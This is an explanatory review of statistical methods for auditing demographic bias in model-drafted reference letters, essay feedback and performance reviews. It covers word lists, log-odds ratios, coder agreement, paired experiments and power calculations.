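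A word list takes the least work of any method. A program divides the number of listed words by the total number of words, and anyone can reproduce the result. But the count doesn't account for grammar. "She led the team" and "she was led by a colleague" both contain "led", and "not confident" counts as confident. Bernstein and colleagues dropped "confident" from their search because it might describe the letter writer, as in "I am confident that she will succeed".

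Wildcards cause further errors by matching unintended words. The standout list of Schmader and colleagues includes every word ending in "est", presumably to catch superlatives such as "brightest", but it also catches "honest" and "request". Their grindstone list includes every word beginning with "work", so a mention of a workshop in a review counts as a reference to hard work.

Errors that are equally common under both names add noise without creating a gap, but pronouns can create one. The broader communal index of Madera, Hebl and Martin counts words about other people, including "him" and "her". If such a list leaves out "his", texts about women will score higher, because "her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his". Replacing all pronouns with a placeholder before counting prevents this.

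A trained classifier is a program that learns a category from labelled examples and then labels new sentences. It can learn that "trained three new colleagues" is agentic although no word in it is on the list. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, measure agency in generated letters as the percentage of sentences that are agentic. They compare the male and female letters with a t-statistic:

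t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average percentage in each set of letters, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of letters. This formula treats the two sets as unrelated, so when each letter has a twin from the same dossier, the researcher should analyse the differences within pairs instead. A classifier also reproduces the judgement of whoever labelled its examples, and may fail on text unlike those examples. One trained on academic letters might misclassify an insurance review.

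A language model can work as a coder without labelled examples. The researcher gives it the definition of a doubt raiser and asks it to quote every one in a draft. This method handles grammar and context much better than a word list, and people can check the quotes. However, the counts may change with the wording of the definition or the version of the model, so the researcher should fix both before coding begins.

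### Finding distinctive words with the log-odds ratio

The methods so far require the researcher to decide in advance which words matter. A different approach is to compare all the words in the two sets of drafts and see which ones are distinctive. Wan and colleagues do this with a plain odds ratio. If a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of Emily's drafts and y₂ times among the n₂ words of Lakisha's, the ratio is

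[y₁ / (n₁ − y₁)] / [y₂ / (n₂ − y₂)]

Rare words can top the list on almost no evidence. For example, a word that appears three times in Emily's drafts and never in Lakisha's has an infinite ratio.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, compared feedback on student essays with a method from Monroe and colleagues that deals with this. It is called the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior. The prior works like a stock of imaginary text that the researcher adds to both sets before counting. It contains each word at its usual rate, which pulls estimates for rare words towards no difference. If the stock has α₀ words in total, α of which are the word in question, then

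δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

A positive δ means that the word is more typical of Emily's drafts. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)]

Suppose each set of drafts has 50,000 words, and "led" appears 120 times for Emily and 80 times for Lakisha. Its overall rate is 0.2%, so a stock of 1,000 imaginary words contains it twice. Then δ = ln(122/50,878) − ln(82/50,918) = 0.398. The standard error is √(1/122 + 1/82) = 0.143, so z is 2.79, which is above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The word that appeared three times for Emily and never for Lakisha has a z of only 0.8.

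The size of the prior can change the conclusion. If the researcher uses the full counts from both sets as the prior, α₀ is 100,000 and α is 200, and z for "led" falls to 1.64. The researcher should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results.

The formula also treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, although drafts from the same notes resemble each other, so z understates the uncertainty. Testing many words also produces false positives, since about 100 of every 2,000 words with no real difference would pass the threshold by chance. Tan, Phalen and Demszky ignored words with fewer than 30 occurrences and focused on those significant for more than one model. A further check is to compare the list with one from a placebo pair, such as Emily and Claire.

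Even a reliable list of words needs interpretation. If "led" is typical of Emily's drafts and "supported" of Lakisha's, someone still has to read the sentences to see who led or supported whom.

### Agreement between coders and shared bias

Two people who code the same drafts will sometimes disagree, and simple percentages make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose they look for doubt raisers in 100 drafts. Both find one in 10 drafts, neither finds one in 80, and each finds one in 5 drafts where the other does not. They agree on 90%, but since each flags only 15% of the drafts, they would agree on 74.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

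κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, researchers use an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts rather than the coders. The blinded coders in the 2018 study of doubt raisers reached 0.86, which is high for such a subtle category.

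Agreement between two coders doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share a prejudice. If they can see the names, both may read "challenging" as a complaint about Lakisha but a compliment to Emily. Hiding the names reduces this risk but may not remove it with real letters, since Alexander and colleagues could still detect a faint signal of gender after removing explicit signs of it.

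A language model that codes its own drafts poses a similar problem. If it tends to describe Black women as "supportive" where it describes White women as "leading", it may also rate the two words as equally strong and report no difference. Hiding the names doesn't help, because the bias is in how the model interprets the words. A model from another developer may have learned the same associations from similar text. The best safeguard is to have people code a random sample of the drafts without seeing the names, then check whether the model's errors are equally common in both groups.

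The researcher can also test the coder by giving it the same draft twice, once under each name. Only the name changes, so any consistent difference in the codes comes from the coder.

### Whether communal language is worse

Calling someone helpful is a compliment, and for some jobs it is the most relevant one. A claims handler who spends the day talking to people after house fires needs to be kind. On this view, a review with more communal words is different but no worse, and a researcher who counts those words against it has adopted the prejudice that the test should expose. Trix and Psenka concede something similar about grindstone adjectives. One of the strongest letters for a woman in their collection calls her "thorough and careful", and the words are impressive there because the letter also describes her achievements.

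The objection is right about the score, but if the notes are identical and the model calls Lakisha helpful more often than Emily, it is still treating them differently, whether or not the difference does harm. Harm is more likely if the warm words replace other comments. Trix and Psenka cite LaCroix's earlier study of college recommendations, which found strings of adjectives such as "polite" and "quiet" where comments on academic ability should have been.

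A researcher should therefore report agentic and communal language separately rather than subtract one from the other. If Lakisha's drafts contain more communal words and just as many of the achievements in her notes, the model has added warmth. If "helpful" replaces the early settlement of the claim, the draft omits something the promotion committee needs to know.

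## Paired experiments on generated references and feedback

In 2023, chatbots wrote reference letters that made men sound somewhat more agentic than women with the same record. Experiments with newer models have mostly found smaller differences, or differences with no consistent direction. The clearest recent effects are in feedback on student essays, where models praised more and criticised less when told that the student was Black, Hispanic, Asian or female. Very few experiments have tested performance reviews.

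### Letters from ChatGPT and Alpaca in 2023

Research on generated references largely begins with Wan and colleagues, who first used prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. ChatGPT called Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, a "well-liked member" of the university, and called Joseph, a male student of the same age, a "natural leader". Across 120 such letters, the odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high for men as for women, and the odds of a communal word were 0.91 times as high. Words about leadership, ability and outstanding quality favoured men by only 6% to 8%, and the researchers did not test whether gaps of that size could be due to chance.

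For the main experiment, Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped the names and gendered words, so that each had a male and a female version. From these biographies, ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford University, wrote 4,228.

The words most typical of each gender only partly fitted the stereotypes. In ChatGPT's letters, "warm", "emotional" and "beauty" were typical of women, but so was "trailblazer". "Expert" and "integrity" were typical of men, but so were "humble" and "kind". In Alpaca's letters, "reliable", "punctual" and "dependable" were typical of men, although several studies of letters written by people found more of these "grindstone" words for women.

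The differences in style were more consistent. The table gives t-statistics for three kinds of sentence. A positive number means the letters for men contained a larger share of that kind of sentence.

| Kind of sentence | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.48 | 3.04 |
| Positive | 5.93 | 1.47 |
| Agentic | 10.47 | 8.42 |

Two of the six results fall short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Chance can't plausibly explain the gaps in agentic sentences, though they are modest. A t-statistic grows with the number of letters, so researchers often measure the size of a gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If half of ChatGPT's letters were for women, its t-statistic of 10.47 corresponds to a d of about 0.27. At that size, a random letter for a man would have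 a larger share of agentic sentences than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time. The classifier that identified these sentences was trained on examples that ChatGPT wrote, so it may share some of ChatGPT's associations.

Wan and colleagues also looked for bias in invented content. They used another program to check whether the biography supported each sentence in the letter, and counted unsupported sentences as invented. This definition is broad because it can include opinions, such as "a joy to work with", that no biography could support.

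They concluded that the models amplify gender bias when they invent things. For example, ChatGPT's invented sentences were more positive than its full letters for men and less agentic than its full letters for women. But they tested only for increases in the men's letters and decreases in the women's. In such a test, a p-value close to 1 means that the difference was clearly in the opposite direction, and wherever one gender showed the predicted change, the p-value for the other was 0.99 or 1.00. So ChatGPT's invented sentences were also more positive in the women's letters and less agentic in the men's. For both models and all three measures, invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders, so these tests don't show that invention amplifies bias.

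Both models are now obsolete. The experiment shows that a model can write differently about men and women with identical biographies, but not how often current models do so.

### Later experiments on letters

Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *What's in a Name?*, studied reference letters for careers in academic medicine. After they registered their predictions, research assistants asked ChatGPT-3.5 for letters for 200 popular American names, starting a new session each time. The letters were for a research job, an early career award or a "kind colleague" award, and each request had a short and a longer version. Including some repeats, ChatGPT wrote 1,400 letters.

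Women's letters contained more words about social relationships for five of the six prompts. For four prompts, they also contained more words that were communal or that guides tell letter writers to avoid. Women's letters contained less agentic language than men's with the short prompts for the two awards, but more with the longer versions. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could therefore have concluded that ChatGPT describes men as more agentic or that it describes women as more agentic, depending on the prompt. One of the longer prompts, for a "hardworking and compassionate colleague" award, produced gender differences in 24 of 28 language categories, only ten of them in the predicted direction.

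The prompts included no information about the person's record, so ChatGPT had to invent it. It credited Nicholas with "groundbreaking discoveries" and praised Abigail's "willingness to help others". The model would have much less to invent if a professor pasted in a CV.

Kaplan and colleagues also generated 100 letters each for Mary and James with the short prompt for the early career award. Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's, although women's letters had contained fewer than men's with the same prompt and all 200 names. A test with one name per gender can therefore give the opposite result from a test with many.

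The newest letter experiment has this weakness. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 descriptions, each covering an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery and the applicant's relationship with the letter writer. In October 2025 they gave each description to ChatGPT-5.0 twice, once with the applicant named Hannah and once with the applicant named Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%. The letters were about equally long, at 310 words for Hannah and 305 for Eric.

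Hannah's letters contained more personal pronouns, more auxiliary verbs such as "can", and more words about communication. When the researchers called both applicants Alex and changed only the pronouns, none of these differences reappeared, but the letters for the female Alex had more words about helping others. Excluding words that directly state gender, the researchers tested 60 differences in language across the two rounds. Four appeared significant, compared with about three expected by chance.

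Mao and colleagues describe the differences as systematic, but chance explains them about as well. Their experiment also could not rule out a modest bias, because it could detect only effects of about d = 0.53 or larger, roughly twice the gap in agentic sentences that Wan and colleagues found in ChatGPT's letters.

These three experiments varied only gender. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) also measures agentic language by race, and covers reviews of professors and biographies as well as letters. In the recommendations that Keita and colleagues generated, names mattered much less than the descriptions in the résumés.

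### Tone, content, length and invented facts

Tone, content, length and invented facts can each change without the others, though letter studies often treat them as a single question of bias. If Lakisha's review is as warm and as long as Emily's but leaves out that she settled a large claim early, only the content is worse. If her review also says that she mentors new staff at weekends, which isn't in the notes, it contains an invented fact that flatters her.

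A general tone score is of little use for letters because nearly all of them are glowing. Kaplan and colleagues planned to compare emotional tone but dropped the measure when almost every letter reached the top of the scale. The letters in the 2026 experiment averaged about 97 out of 99 for both Hannah and Eric.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, measured these outcomes separately in nearly a million summaries of job applicants. They gave artificial résumés and real job advertisements to four models from 2024, and changed only the applicant's name. The names represented eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The instructions required neutral wording such as "they", so the summaries did not reveal the applicant's gender.

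Average length differed by less than one word between groups, and average tone by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The résumés generally supported the factual sentences whatever the name. Word choice varied slightly more when the name changed than when the researchers repeated a request with the same name, and the differences were larger towards the end of the summary. In the evaluative sentence, a few extreme cases accounted for most of the variation, and no group consistently did better.

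An average such as D would miss this kind of instability, but the instability may not be racial or gender bias. The baseline for word choice was a repeat of the same name rather than a placebo pair, so any change of name could produce the extra variation.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found more differences by race than by gender in résumé summaries from six models. It compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and how favourably they portrayed the applicant. Up to 20% of the statistical tests for race found a difference, compared with up to 3% of those for gender. Mixtral 8x7B showed racial differences in about 17% of tests, while Command-R showed none.

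These percentages show how often a difference appeared, not its size or whom it favoured. A difference in reading ease may not matter to an applicant. In some versions, the researchers also added clubs, awards and volunteering that suited the applicant's supposed background, so the summaries were based on different facts.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, created male and female versions of the real care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarise them. The task resembles the insurance company's, because a model shortens a professional's notes about a person for others to read. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma produced summaries that focused more on physical and mental health problems for men and more often played down women's needs. Milder language could do harm here, since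 a person whose needs sound less serious may get less care.

### Feedback on 600 student essays

Tan, Phalen and Demszky tested whether models give different feedback on the same essay when given information about the student. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a school principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models acted as an English teacher and commented on passages from each essay.

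The researchers added one sentence to the prompt describing the student, for example as Black or as having a learning disability. They compared the comments with those for a contrasting label, such as White, or for no label. The table shows some of the words that became more or less common.

| Label and comparison | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
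| Hispanic, compared with White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian, compared with White | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, counterargument, vague, unclear |
| Female, compared with male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, example, detail, data |
| Learning disability, compared with no label | great, help, shorter, simpler | argument, analysis, reasoning, vague |
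| English learner, compared with no label | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |

Some comments used crude stereotypes. GPT-3.5 told a student labelled Hispanic that their cultural background might shape their view of the discovery on Mars, and it used the phrase "girls like us" in a comment to a student labelled female. Overall, Tan, Phalen and Demszky found more praise and less constructive criticism for students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. English learners and low achievers got more spelling and grammar corrections, while high achievers got praise and suggestions for developing their ideas.

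To estimate the size of these shifts, the researchers calculated how much of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of each label, excluding common words and words about the essay topics. The words typical of the "Black" label made up about 1.0% of feedback with no label, 1.4% with the label "White" and 2.9% with the label "Black". The effect of gender was much smaller. The words typical of the "female" label made up 6.1% of feedback with no label, 5.7% with "male" and 6.7% with "female". Some increase was inevitable because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback, but this is unlikely to explain the near-tripling for the "Black" label.

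Identifying these words reliably took many essays. With 300 essays per label, about 90% of the top 20 words were statistically significant, and reaching 100% took all 600. The lists also depended on the assignment. For race and gender, feedback on the community service and Mars essays shared only 24% to 38% of the top words, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation. Some of the words that differed were near-synonyms, so these percentages understate how similar the feedback was.

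When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were smaller, noisier and less consistent, but Black names still increased the use of words typical of the "Black" label. The researchers tested the names on new feedback, so this result doesn't rely on the same text that produced the word lists. It is also more relevant to the insurance company, whose notes contain names but rarely state anyone's race.

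### Swapping gendered words inside essays

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, changed the gendered words in 600 student essays. In 300 essays they replaced male words with female ones, such as "he" with "she", and in the other 300 they did the reverse. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on both versions of each essay. The researchers then converted the feedback into embeddings and measured how far apart the two sets were.

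Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with an effect size (d) between 0.26 and 0.35, while the reverse change had almost no effect. Submitting unaltered essays a second time also made almost no difference, so random variation does not explain the shift.

A simple response to gender does not explain it well either, because both sets of essays compare a male version with a female one. The two sets contained different essays, and some of the swaps may have read oddly. For example, the "Seagoing Cowboys", who took livestock to Europe after the Second World War, became "Seagoing Cowgirls", which a teacher might reasonably question. The gendered words also often described someone in the essay, such as a friend or a driver, rather than the student who wrote it. The distance between two sets of feedback also does not show which set is better.

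Du and colleagues also tested explicit cues by telling the models that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no shift between John and Emily. The effect size (d) of the shift was about 0.2 for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and more than 1.1 for Llama 3 8B.

After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the feedback for Emily was more personal and enthusiastic, but also more directive, while the feedback for John left more choices to the student. The scores only slightly support this. On a measure of language that supports a student's autonomy, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. These scores come from samples of 50 texts, which the researchers drew from groups that were already clearly different.

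### Whether praise can be the harm

More praise and less criticism usually helps the subject of a reference letter, but it can disadvantage a student receiving comments on an essay, which are supposed to help the student improve it. If two students write the same weak paragraph and only one receives a comment that the claim needs evidence, the other has received less useful feedback, even if it is kinder.

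Tan, Phalen and Demszky cite research showing that human teachers also tend to overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Training that discourages offensive answers might have a similar effect on models, though nobody seems to have tested this with feedback.

In a performance review, the effect of praise depends on who reads it. Suppose Lakisha's draft praises her warmly and omits the two late reports, while Emily's mentions them. The promotion committee sees a better record for Lakisha, which helps her and hurts Emily. But Lakisha may also rely on the review to learn what to change. If nobody mentions the late reports, she may keep filing them late until she loses a promotion, and a positivity score would capture the benefit to her but not this harm.

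The evidence that models withhold criticism is incomplete. Tan, Phalen and Demszky inferred it from distinctive words and from reading comments that contained them. They did not count how many of an essay's faults were covered in the feedback under each label, or test whether students would have written better essays with different comments. A more direct test would have teachers list the faults in each essay first, then count how many appear in the model's feedback under each label.

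There is also a good argument for adapting feedback to the learner, as teachers do. Tan, Phalen and Demszky accept that this is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than ignoring who the student is, as long as the teaching approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. They also cite surveys in which teachers wanted AI tools to respond to students' identities.

This argument is strongest for information about how a student learns. A student with a learning disability may benefit from simpler explanations, and an English learner may want a grammar rule spelled out. But the models gave these students fewer comments on evidence and reasoning, even though the arguments in the essays had not improved.

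The argument is much weaker for race and gender. The essay already shows whether the student needs help with English, yet adding the label "Hispanic" led to more comments about English. Encouraging students to draw on their own experience may be good advice for a letter about community service, but it makes little sense for an essay about a landform on Mars. A manager might soften criticism for an employee they know lacks confidence, but a model that softens it because of a name has no such knowledge of the person to go on.

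### Performance reviews and workplace feedback

There is very little direct evidence on generated performance reviews. Textio, which sells software for writing workplace feedback, informally tested an early version of ChatGPT by asking for reviews with prompts that differed only in gender. One prompt, for example, described an engineer who collaborates well with "his" or "her" teammates. Textio reports that ChatGPT's feedback showed the same patterns as its own data on human feedback, in which managers more often called men ambitious and women collaborative. But the test used only a few short prompts with no notes about the employee, and Textio has a commercial interest in the result.

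*It's How You Ask* (2026) studies the writing style of the person asking for the text, not the identity of the person under review. The researchers rewrote real workplace requests to chatbots to include features that are more common in women's writing, then measured the length, complexity, formality and style of the output. If the requester's writing style affects the output, two managers at the insurance company with the same opinion of an employee might get different drafts. A test that changes only the employee's name would not detect this.

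Nobody seems to have published a paired test in which a current model drafts performance reviews from a manager's notes, and experiments on reference letters and essay feedback are a poor substitute. Letters contain almost no criticism, so they reveal little about how a model would describe an employee named Lakisha who turns in reports late. Essay feedback contains criticism, but the model addresses it to the student and has the essay as input. When drafting a review, the model describes an employee to other people and has only the manager's notes.

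The cues and dossiers differ too. The largest effects on essay feedback came from explicit labels, which a manager's notes would seldom include, and many of the letters came from prompts with no record. Most of the letter experiments also provide no evidence about race. Rickman's care records most closely match the company's notes, and in that study only one of the two models treated men and women alike.

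## Statistical power and the number of documents, names and repetitions

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, if that difference exists. A test with low power will usually find no difference, even when the model is biased. Researchers can calculate power before they generate any text and use it to decide how many dossiers, drafts and names they need.

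### The size of a paired test

Suppose the insurance company's researcher scores each draft review for how much credit it gives the employee, then compares the scores under Black and White names. By convention, the measured gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. If the model treats the names alike, a gap that extreme will occur 5% of the time.

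A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a gap when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80% of them fall above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. The test therefore has 80% power, the usual target, when the true gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test would detect at least 80% of the time.

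Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores under each name, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores from the same dossier. The difference within a pair then has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the standard error over N pairs is √[2σ²(1 − ρ)/N]. Setting the true gap δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives

N = 7.84 × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / δ²

To detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.8, the researcher needs about 314 pairs, or 628 drafts. If the drafts for the two groups came from unrelated dossiers, the correlation would be zero and the test would need about 1,568 drafts per group. Even with pairing, small gaps require many drafts, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

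The correlation is high when the employees' records differ widely and the model describes each record consistently. It can be much lower for counts of particular words. The figures that Mao and colleagues report for agentic words in their reference letters imply a correlation of about 0.3. With that correlation, detecting the same gap would require about 1,100 pairs. A small pilot with the company's own notes would show which correlation is more realistic.

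### Dossiers, drafts and names

More dossiers do not reduce every source of error. If the researcher uses N dossiers, m drafts of each dossier under each cue, and K names for each group, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly

τ²/N + 2s²/(Nm) + 2v²/K

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across dossiers, s is the standard deviation across drafts from an identical request, and v is the standard deviation of the average effects of names within one group. Adding dossiers reduces the error from τ and s, while adding drafts of the same dossiers reduces only the error from s. Only adding names reduces the error from v.

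*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the dossier and draft parts of this formula for tests that compare two models on the same questions. In one example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further repetition helps less and less, because it can't reduce the variation between questions.

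The table shows what the insurance company would gain from each purchase if τ is 0.2, s is 0.6 and v is 0.05, all in standard deviations of the score.

| Dossiers | Drafts per dossier and cue | Names per group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 10 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 10 | 50 | 0.07 |

With four names per group, using ten times as many dossiers barely improves the test. Even with unlimited dossiers and drafts, the name term would remain, and the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 × √(2 × 0.05²/4), or about 0.1. Fifty names per group would lower this minimum to about 0.03. With four names, the true minimum is nearer 0.12, because the researcher must estimate the spread between names from very few of them and therefore needs a stricter threshold than 1.96.

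The calculation should include the name term if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about names outside the test. The company does, because few of its employees are called Emily or Lakisha. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. Psychologists face the same problem when they show people a few faces or words. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should choose stimuli by the same criteria they use to choose participants, and that replications often need more stimuli than the original experiment used.

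The formula also assumes that the names are a random sample from some population, which is rarely true. Gaebler and colleagues chose easily classified names, so their results generalise best to other names that signal race and gender strongly.

How much names within a group differ has to be measured. In the hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, the standard deviation between names was only 0.004, and leaving out any one of the 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02. With so little variation, four names per group would be plenty. But those were single-digit ratings, and the choice of names may matter more in prose. In the letters that Kaplan and colleagues generated, the gap in agentic words between Mary and James was in the opposite direction from the gap across 200 names.

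Mixed models, a kind of regression, can estimate several of these sources of variation at once from the data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses them for AI benchmarks. But the estimates can be unstable when there are few names, because each name belongs to only one race and the effect of race may be hard to separate from differences between individual names. In an earlier version of Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking analysis, a mixed model attributed most of the variation to names, and its interval was five times as wide as the one from their original data, even though the model used four times as much data.

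### Yes-or-no outcomes and tied ratings

If the outcome is a yes or a no, most pairs get the same answer under both names. These pairs say nothing about which name does better. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which only one of the two names gets a yes. If b is the share of pairs that favour the White name and c is the share that favour the Black name, 80% power requires about

N = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

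Suppose the White name alone gets a yes in 4% of pairs and the Black name alone in 2%. The formula gives about 1,175 pairs, of which only about 70 would be discordant. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than expected by chance. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) works through sample sizes for this test with data from an experiment on how a misdemeanour arrest record affects job applications.

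A researcher can also report the direction of the disagreement. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how often models refuse requests, uses (b − c)/(b + c), which runs from −1 to 1. This measure is 0.33 in the example, but it would also be 0.33 if the shares were 40% and 20%, which would affect ten times as many people. Researchers should therefore also report the gap in percentage points.

Ratings on a short scale behave much the same way because so many pairs tie. Suppose 90% of pairs get the same rating out of five, 6% favour Emily by one point and 4% favour Lakisha by one point. The average gap is 0.02 points, and detecting it takes about 1,960 pairs. Dropping the ties before averaging would give a gap of 0.2 points, which is ten times too large.

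Averaging several ratings of each file gives a finer measure. A file that gets a 4 in eight runs and a 5 in two averages 4.2, which can differ from its twin's average even if both files usually get a 4. Setting the temperature to zero removes this information, and Miller shows that it can also add variation. If a model's chances of answering the questions on a true-or-false test correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns each chance into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions.

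### Drafts and words that resemble each other

The formulas assume independent pairs, but many experiments reuse the same dossier under several names or wordings. Clustered standard errors correct for this by accounting for correlation between results from the same dossier. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. An experiment with that much clustering needs nine times as many observations to reach the precision that the ordinary standard error implies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

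Gao and colleagues, for example, created four pairs of applications for each job advertisement. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 510 pairs in favour of White names is 13.6 standard errors from zero if the pairs are independent. In the worst case, all four pairs for an advertisement would agree, and the figure would fall to 6.8. The gap is statistically significant either way, but the same correction could make a barely significant gap non-significant.

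Names create clusters too. In Kong's tests of a search model, the link between race and the size of the score change had a p-value below 0.001 with results clustered by profession, but 0.049 with results clustered by pair of names. Kong adds that even 0.049 may be too small, because the same names appeared in several pairs.

The words within a draft also depend on each other. Once the model has described Emily as leading a project, it may use "led" or "leadership" three more times, although it has made only one choice. It is safer to calculate one figure per draft, such as the percentage of agentic words, and then average by dossier. Another option is a permutation test, which Nghiem and colleagues used for the length and tone of their summaries. They shuffled the group labels among the summaries of the same résumé 1,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced differences as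 large as the real ones. Because each summary stays whole, repeated words within it do not distort the test.

To account for names as well, the researcher can shuffle the labels of whole names, so that all the drafts for Lakisha switch groups together. There are 70 ways to divide eight names into two groups of four, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three names per group, there are only 20 ways, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1, however many drafts the model writes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models judge start-up founders, made 5,400 requests in each run but used only three names for each combination of gender and origin. It acknowledges that this leaves few clusters for comparing origins.

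### Testing many words and groups

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If a model has no bias, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. For 2,000 words tested separately, the z-score threshold rises from 1.96 to about 4.2. Tan, Phalen and Demszky used 1.96 and describe no such correction, though their focus on words that were significant for several models gives some protection.

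The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values of M tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 2 × 0.05/M, and so on. The researcher then accepts the largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones. On average, no more than about 5% of the differences accepted this way should be false. When Kaplan and colleagues applied the procedure to their letters, it removed one of 15 significant differences for the short research-job prompt, so multiple testing explains little of what they found.

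When a test covers several groups, researchers often compare the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups with the difference between two runs of the same request. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that this comparison overstates the effect of names. The range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a model with no bias would seem to respond to names more than twice as strongly as to chance. In an earlier draft, they themselves took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of a substantial disparity. The right baseline is the range of six runs under the same name.

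No correction works if the researcher chooses what to test after reading the drafts, because nobody can count the comparisons the researcher would have made if the drafts had been different. Preregistration addresses this by having the researcher publish the main outcome, the word lists, the names, the number of drafts and the planned analysis before generating any text. Later changes are acceptable if the researcher discloses them. Vohra and Ravikiran added five experiments after their main analysis and reported them separately from their 36 planned comparisons. For word searches, the researcher can instead find distinctive words in half of the dossiers and test only those words in the other half.

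### Equivalence tests and trivial gaps

A non-significant result does not show that a model is fair. With 50 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the insurance company's test would have a standard error of 0.09 and would miss a true gap of 0.1 about four times out of five. A significant result from such a small test would overstate that gap, because only an estimate above about 0.18 can be significant.

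An equivalence test requires evidence that any gap is too small to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than that. In the usual version, the entire 90% confidence interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. Suppose the company chooses a margin of 0.1 and estimates a gap of 0.03. With 314 pairs, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09, so the test shows equivalence. With 50 pairs, it runs from −0.12 to 0.18, so the data don't rule out a gap large enough to matter in either direction. The estimated gap is not statistically significant at either sample size. If the true gap is zero, about 343 pairs give an 80% chance of showing equivalence at this margin.

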